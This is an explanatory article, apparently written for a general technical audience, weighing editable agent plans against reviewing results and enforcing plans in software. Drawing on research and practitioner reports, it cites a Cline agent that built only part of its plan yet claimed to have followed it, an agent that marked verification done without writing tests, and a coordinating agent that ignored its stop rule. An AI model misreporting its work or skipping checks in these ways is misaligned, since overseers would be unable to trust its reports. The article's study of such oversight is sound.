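# Should AI agents expose an editable intermediate plan that humans can inspect?

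## Agent plans and their precedent in software modelling

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. Many agents now begin by writing a plan, a structured description of proposed steps that a person can read, change and approve before the work starts. This is an *intermediate plan* because it comes between the user's request and the agent's actions. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that such "plan modes" have become standard in AI programming tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and VSCode.

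Programmers have tried a similar arrangement in model-driven engineering (MDE), which grew out of design tools of the 1980s. Engineers describe a program in diagrams or a small special-purpose language, and software generates code from the description. Supporters hoped that people would design and correct programs by editing the description and leave the code to the tools. Their experience is relevant to whether an editable plan would give people real control over what an agent does.

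### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The software around the AI model assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a shell that runs commands. The model reads the prompt and produces either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the same cycle into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The recorded sequence of actions and their results is called the agent's *trajectory*.

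Each query in Codex is independent, so the prompt must contain any information the model uses about earlier steps. When the prompt grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. A plan in the prompt is therefore one part of the text, and its share shrinks as the work goes on.

An agent can get its plan in several ways. Developers sometimes write a general plan into the agent's standing instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies program-repair agents, whose developers typically give them a four-part plan: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. In a plan mode, the agent instead writes a plan for the particular task, and the user can revise it. The agent may also rewrite its plan while working. Codex gives the model an `update_plan` tool for this, alongside the shell and web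 search.

None of this makes the agent follow the plan. Liu and colleagues call the plan "only advisory" because the model reasons afresh over its current context at every step, and its next action may or may not match the plan. They suspect that the plan's influence fades as error messages and file contents accumulate after it in the context. An *advisory plan* is one that the agent has in its context but that no software makes it follow. An *enforced plan* is one that software outside the model uses to decide which actions can run, or in what order.

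*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with three set-ups that use the same AI models and available actions. In the first, the agent runs the plain loop with no declared plan. In the second, it writes a plan and then runs the same loop with the plan as extra context. In the third, it declares what type of plan the task needs, and a fixed routing program hands the task to an executor built for that type, so the plan's structure sets the order of events. Only the third set-up enforces anything, and it enforces only the structure. The model still chooses the actions within each step and could choose badly.

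### A plan for a shop's checkout

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes to the checkout. The agent reads some of the shop's code and writes this plan:

1. Find where the checkout code calculates the order total.
2. Add a function that checks a discount code and reduces the total. Keep the valid codes in a settings file, and leave the database layout alone.
3. Add a box for the code to the checkout page.
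4. Run the existing payment tests.
5. Write and run new tests for valid, expired and misspelt codes.

The owner could make several changes to the plan without touching any code. She could reword step 2 so that the discount applies to goods but not to delivery, and add a step for refunds, which the agent omitted. She could also have the payment tests run at the start as well as at step 4, to show which tests were already failing before the new code was written.

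Step 2 also assumes, less obviously, that the shop doesn't need to record which customers have used a code. A settings file can hold a list of valid codes, but it is a poor place for that record. If the owner wants each customer to use a code only once, the obvious place to store the record is the database, which the plan leaves unchanged. She has to allow changes to the database, store the record elsewhere or give up the rule. The plan lets her make that choice before any software is written, if she notices that she needs to.

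Leaving the database layout alone is a restriction on every action, so it isn't really a step with a place in the order, either. Someone checking it has to go through all the actions in the trajectory, whereas to check whether the agent ran the payment tests, they need only find that action.

A plan is easy to confuse with other text that agents produce or receive, such as the private reasoning a model generates before it acts. Bolin shows that Codex stores this reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, separate from the tool calls and their outputs, which are in plain text. The owner might read the summary, but there is nothing in it for her to edit, and the full reasoning may cover matters that never reach the plan.

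A log records what an agent has already done, so the owner could learn from it that the agent skipped the payment tests, but only after it had skipped them. *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, has an activity feed that condenses clicking, typing and scrolling into short descriptions, and a separate panel for the plan.

A specification describes the result but not how to achieve it. For example, a specification of the discount feature could be "A valid code lowers the total by the stated percentage, and an expired code changes nothing." In *spec-driven development*, people write a specification, usually in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes the code from it. In practice, specifications and plans overlap. The restriction on the database, for instance, could appear in either.

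### Forms of plan

The checkout plan is numbered text, the simplest form and the one that most people can read without training, but it is imprecise. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares plans in ordinary language with plans in PDDL, a formal planning language in which every action has explicit preconditions and effects. The ordinary-language plans often left out implicit requirements or included low-level assumptions that might not hold. About 61% of their steps matched steps that human annotators had written, compared with 68% for PDDL. This improvement is modest, and few shop owners could edit a plan written in PDDL.

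A task list adds a status to each step. In the prototype that Kumar and colleagues built for Microsoft Excel, each step moves from pending to in progress to done while the agent works. Users can add, remove, reorder and reword steps directly. The researchers told the agent to keep plans to seven steps of one sentence each and to leave out low-level implementation detail, so these plans omit much of what the agent will do.

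The same researchers surveyed Claude Code, VSCode, Cursor, Cline and the spreadsheet agent Shortcut AI in June 2026 and found that none let users manipulate the steps of a plan in place. All five asked clarifying questions and showed progress, but three did not keep the plan in view. In the survey, users usually altered a plan by sending the agent a message about it, though the researchers warn that these products change quickly.

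A dependency graph shows which steps need the results of which others. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan this way in AMBIPOM, a prototype in which several specialised agents share a task. Each node in the graph is a subtask that one agent can carry out, and each edge carries data from one subtask to the next. Unlike the numbered version, a graph of the checkout plan would show that one agent could build the box on the page while another writes the discount function, but that the new tests depend on both.

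AMBIPOM also separates two ways of editing that other tools tend to treat as one. If the user deletes a node or redraws an edge, ordinary software applies exactly that change without an AI model. If the user writes "make this part simpler", an AI model rewrites the plan or only the selected part. The user then has to reread the plan, because the new version contains the model's interpretation of the request.

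The last form is a program. Anthropic offers "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, in which Claude writes a JavaScript script and separate software runs it, launching many subordinate agents in the order the script specifies. A person can read the script and run it again. The idea is older in robotics. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) traces it to a system called Code as Policies, in which a language model receives a list of the robot's perception and control functions and writes code that calls them. Programs can express conditions and loops, which are awkward to write as numbered text, and a person can read the same text that the computer runs. The same survey points out that programs can also contain invalid operations or unsafe sequences of actions. A reader who cannot program is unlikely to find them.

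Plans differ in how long they stay fixed as well as in form. Oota and colleagues distinguish four patterns. A predefined plan does not change once work begins. With a sequential plan, the agent revises the remaining steps after seeing the result of each step. In a hierarchical plan, one agent assigns subgoals to others. In the search pattern, the agent drafts several plans, carries out each separately and keeps the most promising outcome. A person's approval covers less under some patterns than others. Under the sequential pattern the owner approves a first draft, and under the search pattern she would need to approve every candidate.

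### When a person can act

Before the agent acts, a person can answer its questions, edit the plan and approve or reject it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a prototype for people and agents working together, the user changes the plan by hand or by message and then presses "Accept Plan". It helps if the agent cannot act before the plan is approved. Kumar and colleagues first instructed a single agent to both plan and act, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning. They replaced it with two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools.

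During execution, a person can stop the agent, inspect what it has produced and change the remaining steps. The Excel prototype lets a user run the plan up to a chosen step. In one worked example, a woman making a household budget runs the first four steps and looks at the spreadsheet before continuing. AMBIPOM can run one node at a time and shows the code, calculations or search results behind each output. *Plover* lets users revise the plan midway while keeping completed work. It labels the current version as a draft, a proposal or locked, so users can tell a suggestion from a settled plan.

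After execution, the plan can still serve as a checklist for reviewing the trajectory and the finished work. The shop owner can look for the payment tests in the trajectory and inspect the database. This review is more useful when the agent's actions can be undone. A code change is usually simple to reverse, but a payment or an email to every customer is much harder to take back.

### Software models and generated code

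A *software model* is an abstract description of a program that leaves out details irrelevant to the model's purpose. Many models are diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of graphical notations that appeared in 1997 and merged several competing ones. The Object Management Group, a consortium of companies, controls the standard.

A software model of the shop might contain a box labelled "Order", a box labelled "Discount code" and a line between them, marked to show that an order has at most one discount code. A code generator applies fixed rules to the diagram. It turns each box into a class, the unit in which many programming languages bundle data with the operations on it. Each attribute in a box becomes a field of that class, and the line becomes a reference from one class to the other. If the owner later allows two discount codes per order, a programmer changes the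 marking on the line and runs the generator again.

Those boxes describe structure but not behaviour, such as what happens when a customer types in an expired code. UML has other diagrams for behaviour, including one that shows an order passing from open to discounted to paid. A generator can produce a complete program from diagrams only if it has both kinds and they specify everything the program must do.

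The Object Management Group's version of the approach, Model Driven Architecture, works in two stages. Engineers describe the application without reference to any particular technology. Tools then convert that description into a second model for a chosen platform, and generate code from that model. A variant called Executable UML uses a program called a model compiler to do the conversion in a single step. *Make Models Be Assets*, an article in favour of this approach, explains that the model records only that one part of a system sends a signal to another. The compiler determines whether that signal becomes an ordinary function call or a message across a network.

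### Sketch, blueprint and program

People disagreed for years about what such diagrams were for. In *UML Distilled*, Fowler sorts their uses into three categories, which he and the software engineer Steve Mellor came up with independently.

A **sketch** shows only the parts of a design that developers want to discuss. They often draw it on a whiteboard, and might spend ten minutes on it before a few hours of programming. Nobody expects it to be complete or minds much if it breaks the rules of the notation.

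A **blueprint** is meant to be complete, with a designer making all the design decisions so that a programmer can carry them out with little further thought. Fowler's note *Uml As Blueprint* (2003) compares this to bridge-building and gives the economic reasoning that a few rare and expensive designers would draw the plans for many cheaper coders to build.

When the diagrams are the program, tools compile them directly into running software. Fowler considers diagrams a programming language if every step from software model to code is automatic, and blueprints if any step is manual.

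Agent plans fall along the same range. The seven-sentence plans in the Excel prototype are close to sketches. A long plan that names every file and function is more like a blueprint, with an AI model in place of the cheaper coder. An Anthropic workflow script is a program. The comparison helps separate how detailed a plan is from how firmly it governs the work, since even a complete blueprint can depend on the builder to follow it.

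Model-driven engineering (MDE) is a fair precedent for agent plans because it also put an editable description between what people wanted and the code that ran, and it faced the problems of having two descriptions of the same thing. *Make Models Be Assets* complained about sketches and blueprints that developers maintained separately from the code: "The models themselves have no lasting value." *Drift* is growing disagreement between a description and the thing it describes, and an agent's plan can drift as soon as the agent does something unplanned. Some modelling tools tried to maintain *round-trip consistency*, in which changes to the diagram carry over to the code and vice versa.

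Software modelling is an imperfect precedent for agent plans. A code generator applies the same rules every time, while an AI model may interpret the same plan differently from one run to the next. Engineers sometimes maintained software models for years, whereas an agent can write a plan in seconds, and it can be discarded once the job is over.

### Oversight and binding

Whether agents should expose an editable plan depends on two questions that discussions of plan modes often merge. The first is whether the plan helps people oversee the agent by letting them understand it, find its faults and develop *calibrated trust*, which means trusting it when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. The second is whether the plan constrains the agent to do what the person approved.

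An agent may depart from a plan that its user has checked carefully, or follow one whose flaws the user missed. The shop owner might read her five steps carefully and correct the rule on delivery charges, only for the agent to hit an obstacle at step 2 and add a column to the database anyway. Or software might block every change to the database, as the plan requires, while she fails to notice that a settings file cannot stop customers from reusing a code. *Magentic-UI* hypothesizes that people who have planned together with an agent can watch it less closely while it works. That would make sense for the owner only if she could spot the plan's flaws and the agent kept to the plan.

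## The case for showing people an editable plan

Most people who argue for editable plans also build them. Some work for companies that sell coding tools, so they have products to promote, and others are researchers who have designed prototypes for editing plans. Both groups think a person's attention is most useful before the agent acts, when changing course takes only a sentence.

### Correcting a misreading early

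GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which introduces a toolkit called Spec Kit, gives the example of a user who asks for "add photo sharing to my app" and leaves the AI model to guess at what could be thousands of unstated requirements. The user often learns which guesses were wrong only when the work is well under way. In the example that opens Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026), there is nothing wrong with the code itself, but the agent has changed a dozen files by the time the user realises that she wanted a different approach.

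It is unclear how much work people throw away because an agent misread their request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version, but developers discard code for many other reasons too.

A plan shows some of the agent's guesses while they are still easy to change. The planning agent that Kumar and colleagues built for Excel asks the user about ambiguities. If the user ignores a question, the agent has instructions not to repeat it, so it makes an assumption and states it in the plan, where the user can correct it. *Magentic-UI* argues that because an agent may work for minutes or hours, clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand should take much less effort than repairing the result.

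Whether reading plans saves time depends on how often the user catches a misreading. Suppose the shop owner needs two minutes to read a plan and an hour to redo a misread task. Reading plans saves her time if she catches a misreading in more than one task out of thirty. If redoing the task takes only four minutes, she has to catch one in more than half of her tasks.

The argument also assumes that people know what they want before they see a result. The owner may not realise that the discount shouldn't apply to delivery until she sees an order total. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions with AI coding tools, found that developers rarely specified tasks upfront and asked about designs and existing code throughout their sessions, not mainly before coding began.

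*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty by letting planning and execution alternate. Its prototype for scientists puts the plan inside a document, where a researcher can run a few steps, see what the agent found and then change the rest of the plan. When work turns out wrong, Cursor's *Plan Mode* instead recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. Cursor considers this often faster than correcting an agent in the middle of a task. Both approaches allow for misreadings that get past the first plan.

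### Deciding what to build

Advocates also think people's judgement is worth more on some decisions than on others. In *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker points out that most programming languages still make people describe how to do a task, as they did sixty years ago. SQL, the language for querying databases, is an exception because the programmer describes the data she wants and the database system works out how to fetch it. Brooker expects AI agents to extend that arrangement to ordinary programs. In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, the agent writes requirements, then a design and a list of tasks, and the user can revise them before the agent writes code. GitHub's Spec Kit has similar stages, and GitHub says their core benefit is separating the stable "what" from the flexible "how".

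Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and Claude divide these decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Decisions about what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished counted as planning. Decisions about which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run counted as execution.

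On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per user prompt. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Those figures show who makes the decisions, not who makes them better. Users may leave execution to Claude because it is tedious. The study's results on expertise are more relevant. The AI model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, and whether the session ended in a "verified success", meaning that the user got what they set out to get and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, Anthropic found that 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or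 higher. A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else.

This fits the claim that people contribute most by understanding the problem. But the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts, which weakens the evidence because a smooth session may make its user look more expert. The study also doesn't compare sessions in which people reviewed a plan with sessions in which they didn't.

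Users sometimes know more than the agent about the method as well. *Magentic-UI* gives the example of a user who asks for a Surface laptop charger, which the agent plans to look for on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger and can change that step.

In actual plans, "what" and "how" overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, recommends plans that name the files to be changed, which would count as an execution decision in Anthropic's study. In the shop owner's plan, the settings file is a technical choice that limits what the discount codes can do, and the argument depends on her noticing that limit.

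### Changing one step

A user who spots a mistake needs to correct it without disturbing everything else. *Plover* illustrates what can go wrong when an agent hides its plan. In its invented scenario, a compliance analyst asks an agent to copy figures from a spreadsheet and a PDF into a long form in an old reporting system. The table lists the five problems she runs into and the Plover prototype's remedy for each.

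| Problem | What happens to the analyst | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque planning | The agent starts work without showing her a stable plan. | She gets a list of steps to edit and approve. |
| Silent adaptation | An unexpected dialog box appears, and the agent changes course without explaining what changed or why. | Changes appear as proposals that she can compare with the current plan. |
| Weak grounding for correction | The agent types a value into the wrong field, and she has no precise way to show it the right one. | She can draw on a screenshot. |
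| All-or-nothing correction | She sends a new prompt, and the agent reworks the whole task. | Revisions affect only the steps still to come. |
| Weak verification | The agent reports that it has finished, without making clear where it was unsure or failed along the way. | A timeline marks each step as completed, active or failed. |

Plover avoids all-or-nothing correction by splitting the plan into completed and pending steps. A revision may replace any of the pending steps but must leave the completed ones unchanged. The analyst keeps her progress and has less to reread. However, the rule doesn't undo anything, so the value in the wrong field stays there until a new step corrects it.

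AMBIPOM protects the rest of the plan in a similar way. He and colleagues give the AI model only the part being changed, along with the inputs and outputs it has to preserve. The software then fits the revised part back into the original plan. In Cocoa, a user can also take over a single step or change its output, for example by adding papers that the agent missed before it summarises them.

An edit to the plan can also last longer than a chat prompt. Brooker used Kiro to build the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and found that its "Auto Solve" button started a new game instead of solving the one in progress. He added two lines to the requirements file and told the agent to update the code to match, rather than asking for a fix in the chat. The requirement stayed in the file, where the agent could consult it when making later changes.

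These edits are precise in the text of the plan or specification, but they change the agent's behaviour just as precisely only if the agent follows the edited step and leaves the others alone. An advisory plan doesn't guarantee this. Some corrections are also hard to write into a plan. "Enter the total in the box on the right" is ambiguous on a form with several such boxes, and all six people who tried an early version of *Plover* found marking a screenshot more precise than words for this purpose. *Plover*'s design also assumes that users know how to do the task well enough to correct the agent.

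### A record for later reviewers

An approved plan may be useful to someone who never saw the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's lesson tells engineers to ask for a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it. They should question the plan, for instance about its riskiest step, until a colleague could do the work from the plan alone. They then save the approved version with the code as `plan.md`, and a reviewer later compares the finished changes with it.

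The lesson's sample plan is for a web page where people can check the status of their claims. It lists three files, tests for four kinds of claim, and a requirement to store results temporarily, because an underlying service accepts only 50 requests per second. A reviewer who found no temporary storage in the code would know to ask about it. The sample also shows how easily a plan can be incomplete. Its last step adds the page to the site's navigation, which would probably mean changing a file that isn't on the list.

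Checking an agent's work against its plan depends on people keeping the plan current. Anthropic tells engineers to update `plan.md` whenever the work departs from it, and suggests using software to enforce this. The reviewer also needs the originally approved version, because a plan updated to match the code no longer shows where the work departed from the original. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent followed the plan, which may itself contain mistakes.

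Few open-source projects seem to keep plans for reviewers. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in ten of them, with 66 in a single repository. Developers had revised only seven of the files after first saving them. The search covered only three folders that particular tools use, so it would have missed a `plan.md` saved elsewhere. It would also have missed plans that Cursor saves by default in the user's home directory, outside the project. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many people read plans, but it gives little sign that teams routinely maintain them.

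### Plan review in late 2026

Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code offer plan review, and so do several other coding tools. OpenAI's *Best practices* calls the plan mode in Codex the "easiest and most effective option" for most users. xAI's *Plan Mode* and JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describe a similar feature, in which the agent explores the code, drafts a plan and waits for approval. Google's Antigravity produces task lists and plans that users can comment on, so they don't have to scroll through records of the agent's actions. Outside programming, Microsoft has added a plan mode to Excel Copilot, based on the work of Kumar and colleagues.

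Users usually edit the plan by opening it as a text file. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* describes a "Review Plan" card that lets users open the file, change it, attach comments, and approve or reject the plan. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut opens the plan in the user's text editor.

In many tools, though, plan review is optional. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions normally start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and the user doesn't have to approve a plan. This seems inconsistent with the Anthropic lesson that recommends plan mode as the default. Snowflake's data agent also acts immediately by default, according to *Agent mode and Plan mode*, and Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes a switch that users can leave off. Microsoft, Cursor and xAI all advise skipping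 the plan for small, clear changes, where reading it would probably take more time than it saves.

None of these companies says how often people use the feature, though GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* announces that businesses can track their own use. Anthropic's study classed 14% of sessions as mainly planning or exploring. That figure includes sessions where people asked how existing code works and excludes those that began with a plan and went on to build something.

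For those who do use it, approving the plan can be the last decision they make before the work is finished. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but the approval screen lets them continue in auto mode. VS Code users approve the plan and the agent's actions separately, and can choose how many actions need confirmation. Anthropic describes a shift from watching the agent make each edit to reviewing plans and other documents after longer periods of unsupervised work.

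## The case for reviewing results and actions instead

A person who approves a plan and then leaves the agent to work makes her main decision when she knows least about how the work will go. Skeptics of plan review would rather she spent her time running the software, reading the changed code and controlling the few actions that could do lasting harm. Several of these skeptics write plans themselves but object to relying on them.

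### Approving a plan too early

An agent usually writes its plan after reading some of the code but before changing anything or running the result. Suppose the shop's checkout calculates the order total in two places, once for the page and once for the payment company. The agent may discover the second calculation only when the payment tests fail at step 4. By then, the owner has approved a plan that mentions only one. She couldn't have decided what to do about the other, because neither she nor the agent knew it existed.

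Kent Beck, who devised a programming method based on constant feedback, objects to spec-driven development. He finds it "bizarre" to assume that nobody will learn anything during the programming that would change the specification (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). Fowler agrees, and thinks people need to experiment before they understand a system well enough to specify it.

Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, replies that critics confuse the method with waterfall development, in which a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code. He accepts that teams rarely know all their requirements at the start, and he wants them to keep revising the specification as they learn. This is a fair answer to Beck, but it weakens the case for approval. If the owner revises her plan based on results, she has to look at them anyway, and her first approval covers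 only a draft.

### Böckeler's trial of Kiro and Spec Kit

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks with more than 20 years' experience, reports on three tools she tried in September 2025 in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). When she asked Amazon's Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements document with four "user stories" (short statements of what a user wants and why) and a total of 16 acceptance criteria.

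She gave GitHub's Spec Kit a larger job, building a pop-up window to summarise data from an existing dashboard. It generated many text files in markdown format that repeated each other and the existing code. She found them so tedious that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". The third tool, Tessl, reminded her of model-driven projects from early in her career.

In Böckeler's most telling example, the Spec Kit agent researched the existing program during planning and wrote notes on the classes already there. It later treated those notes as a specification for new classes and generated them all again, creating duplicates. A reviewer could have found the notes accurate and approved them, because the agent made its mistake afterwards. Böckeler also saw the agent take one of the project's standing principles much too far. She asks whether the files and checklists give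 people a false sense of control.

One expert's trial can show that such failures happen even to a careful user, but not how often they happen. Böckeler didn't time the work or build the same feature with and without the tools, and she never finished the Spec Kit feature. She estimates that she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the tool and reading its output. AI models and tools have also improved a great deal since then. Böckeler often writes her own specification before handing work to an agent, so her experience is stronger evidence against these particular workflows than against planning.

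Some of her colleagues had more success. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) describes several teams using the toolkit, mostly on existing programs. One team found that working through a specification, a plan and a task list revealed problems earlier. Teams also complained that the wordy files were tiring to read, and limiting how many the tool produced helped. On a Thoughtworks podcast eight months after her article, Böckeler still doubted that people read what these tools generate. She pointed out that a team can work through 25 planning files, then look at the website for two seconds and notice something it had missed.

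### Long documents or small steps

Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) measures how much effort reading takes. A developer at this software consultancy deleted a feature of about 1,000 lines from a go-karting app and rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two stages. The table compares the totals with the developer's usual method of asking for a piece small enough to review in ten minutes, trying it out and then asking for the next.

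| | Spec Kit | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's working time | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Planning documents | About 4,800 lines | None |
| Code | About 1,000 lines | 1,000 lines |
| Developer's time reviewing and testing | About 5.5 hours | 24 minutes |

The Spec Kit version also failed when the developer first ran it, because of a simple coding mistake that no change to the specification would have fixed. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the developer had built the feature before and so had little to learn from a specification. The developer also thought that two hours spent reading the first plan might have been unnecessary.

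Zaninotto (2025), who runs a software company, gives a more extreme example in *Spec-Driven Development*. Spec Kit produced eight files and 1,300 lines of text for a feature that displays the current date. Zaninotto complains of "double code review" because developers read code in the plan and again in the finished program. In another case, an agent marked the task "verify implementation" as done without writing any automated tests. Zaninotto prefers to pick the riskiest assumption about a product, build the simplest experiment that would test it, and repeat.

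Much of this criticism doesn't apply to short plans. The owner can read five steps in a minute or two, and Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, found that Claude Code's instructions ask for a plan concise enough to scan quickly. But a short plan leaves more choices to the agent, and the agent may still depart from it. When Ronacher examined the tool in December 2025, even the ban on editing code during planning was only an instruction to the model. Ronacher still wants a plan file to read and edit before the agent acts.

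A developer who works in small steps, checking every ten minutes, also can't leave an agent running overnight. Brooker says the largest gains in speed come from teams whose agents can run for long periods without human involvement, and that specifications make this possible. He gives no figures, and his employer sells Kiro.

The size and age of a project probably matter too. Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026) describes building a new bioinformatics program in a day with spec-kit, though its author typically uses something lighter for existing code. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed online discussions. They found that people used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. Users reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took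 more work.

Böckeler, Fowler and Zaninotto base their claim that small steps have the better record on decades of experience with human programmers, not on measurements of agents. Some supporters of specifications also favor small steps. Laura Tacho of Amazon Web Services, the other speaker on the Thoughtworks podcast, agrees that smaller changes carry less risk.

### Testing the result

Checking results instead of plans requires someone to define a correct result, and checks cheap enough to run after every change. According to Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), ordinary software can find duplicated code, untested code and departures from the program's intended structure, often within seconds. Such software might have caught the duplicate classes in her own trial. An AI reviewer can judge subtler matters, such as whether a solution is needlessly complicated,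 but it costs more and is less consistent.

Neither kind of check reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. Böckeler also thinks people who give agents a lot of freedom put too much faith in tests the agents wrote themselves. In the shop, the new tests for valid, expired and misspelt codes could all pass even if customers can reuse a code as often as they like. The agent had no information about the owner's rule, so it had no basis for testing it.

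O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* supports plans by arguing that starting from a rough goal takes more work than it seems to. The user reviews the output, explains what she meant, asks for changes and reruns the tests, and someone still has to judge whether the result meets the real goal.

One way to meet this objection is to write the tests first. Fowler describes how the programmer Obie Fernandez built an application of nearly 13,000 lines with Claude Code, usually starting each feature with a test the program did not yet pass. Fernandez credits the tests with keeping a person involved, since nobody can write a meaningful test for something they don't understand. Like a plan, such tests record a person's intentions in advance, and a computer can check the program against them. The shop owner could list the cases that matter to her, but if she can't program, she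 would need help confirming that the tests cover them.

### Reading the finished changes

People can catch some of what tests miss by reading the code, but agents now produce it faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or code changes submitted for review, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

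The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which suggests that lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality. But a count of reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier, while 40% saw an increase in subtly incorrect code and 26% saw a decrease. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people usually viewed their mail, which the team realised only after accepting the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar pressure beyond a single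 company, with 77.8% of 239 respondents saying that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common.

AI reviewers haven't removed the bottleneck. Most developers whom Newman and colleagues asked thought AI made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each.

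Supporters of plans see this as a reason to use human judgement earlier. A practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says that code built from one's own specification is "a lot less effort to review". The survey by Newman and colleagues gives this some support. When asked which two changes to the review process had helped most, 27% of developers chose having authors check their own work first, and 26% chose telling reviewers more about the author's intent. One manager has the team save a plan with each change so that reviewers can see that intent.

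None of these studies, however, compares the time people spend reviewing changes with and without an approved plan. The Scott Logic trial showed no sign that planning shortened the review. After about three hours with the planning documents, the developer took 30 minutes to review 689 lines of code, but only 15 minutes to review 1,000 lines built in small steps.

### Checking and undoing actions

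Automatic checks can also apply to individual actions. Software could block any command that changes the layout of the shop's database, whether or not the plan mentions it. Someone has to write the rule beforehand, and every action that might break it has to pass through the software. Writing the rule is easy for an instruction like "leave the database layout alone" but not for one like "don't annoy the customers".

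The check also needs to be independent of the agent. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, in which Claude Code ran its own checks. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the changed files with those the tasks had listed, and it was told to stop if it found any others. It recorded unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those cases. Most of these changes came from the researchers' own requests or from other software, and the agents doing the tasks almost always kept to their listed files. Even so, the coordinating agent was able to ignore its own stop rule in the other seven cases.

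When an agent's actions are easy to reverse, people can fix a mistake without having foreseen it. They need a saved copy of the earlier state, and someone has to notice the problem before other work depends on it. But restoring a saved copy won't unsend an email to every customer, so supporters of plans are right that a person may need to step in before actions like that.

Instead of asking the owner to approve a whole plan, the agent's software could pause just before the email goes out and show her the text and recipients. She would then know much more than when she approved a step called "notify customers". This works if someone has marked emails as needing approval, and if the requests are rare enough for her to read each one carefully. A plan could still warn her that an email was coming, but only the pause would catch one that the agent decided to send after the plan was made.

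## The case for plans that software enforces

The shop owner can approve a good plan that the agent then ignores, and if she reviews only the result, she won't find out until afterward. Some researchers and programmers want software to hold the agent to the plan while it works. They think people should trust a plan only to the extent that something other than the AI model enforces it.

Columbia DAPLab (2026), a university research group, argues for enforced plans from its experience with Cline, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent would plan to build both the visible part of an application and the part that runs on a server, build only one, and report that it had followed its plan. The group thinks agents have the rules they need, but the rules "are not binding".

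### Text and reminders

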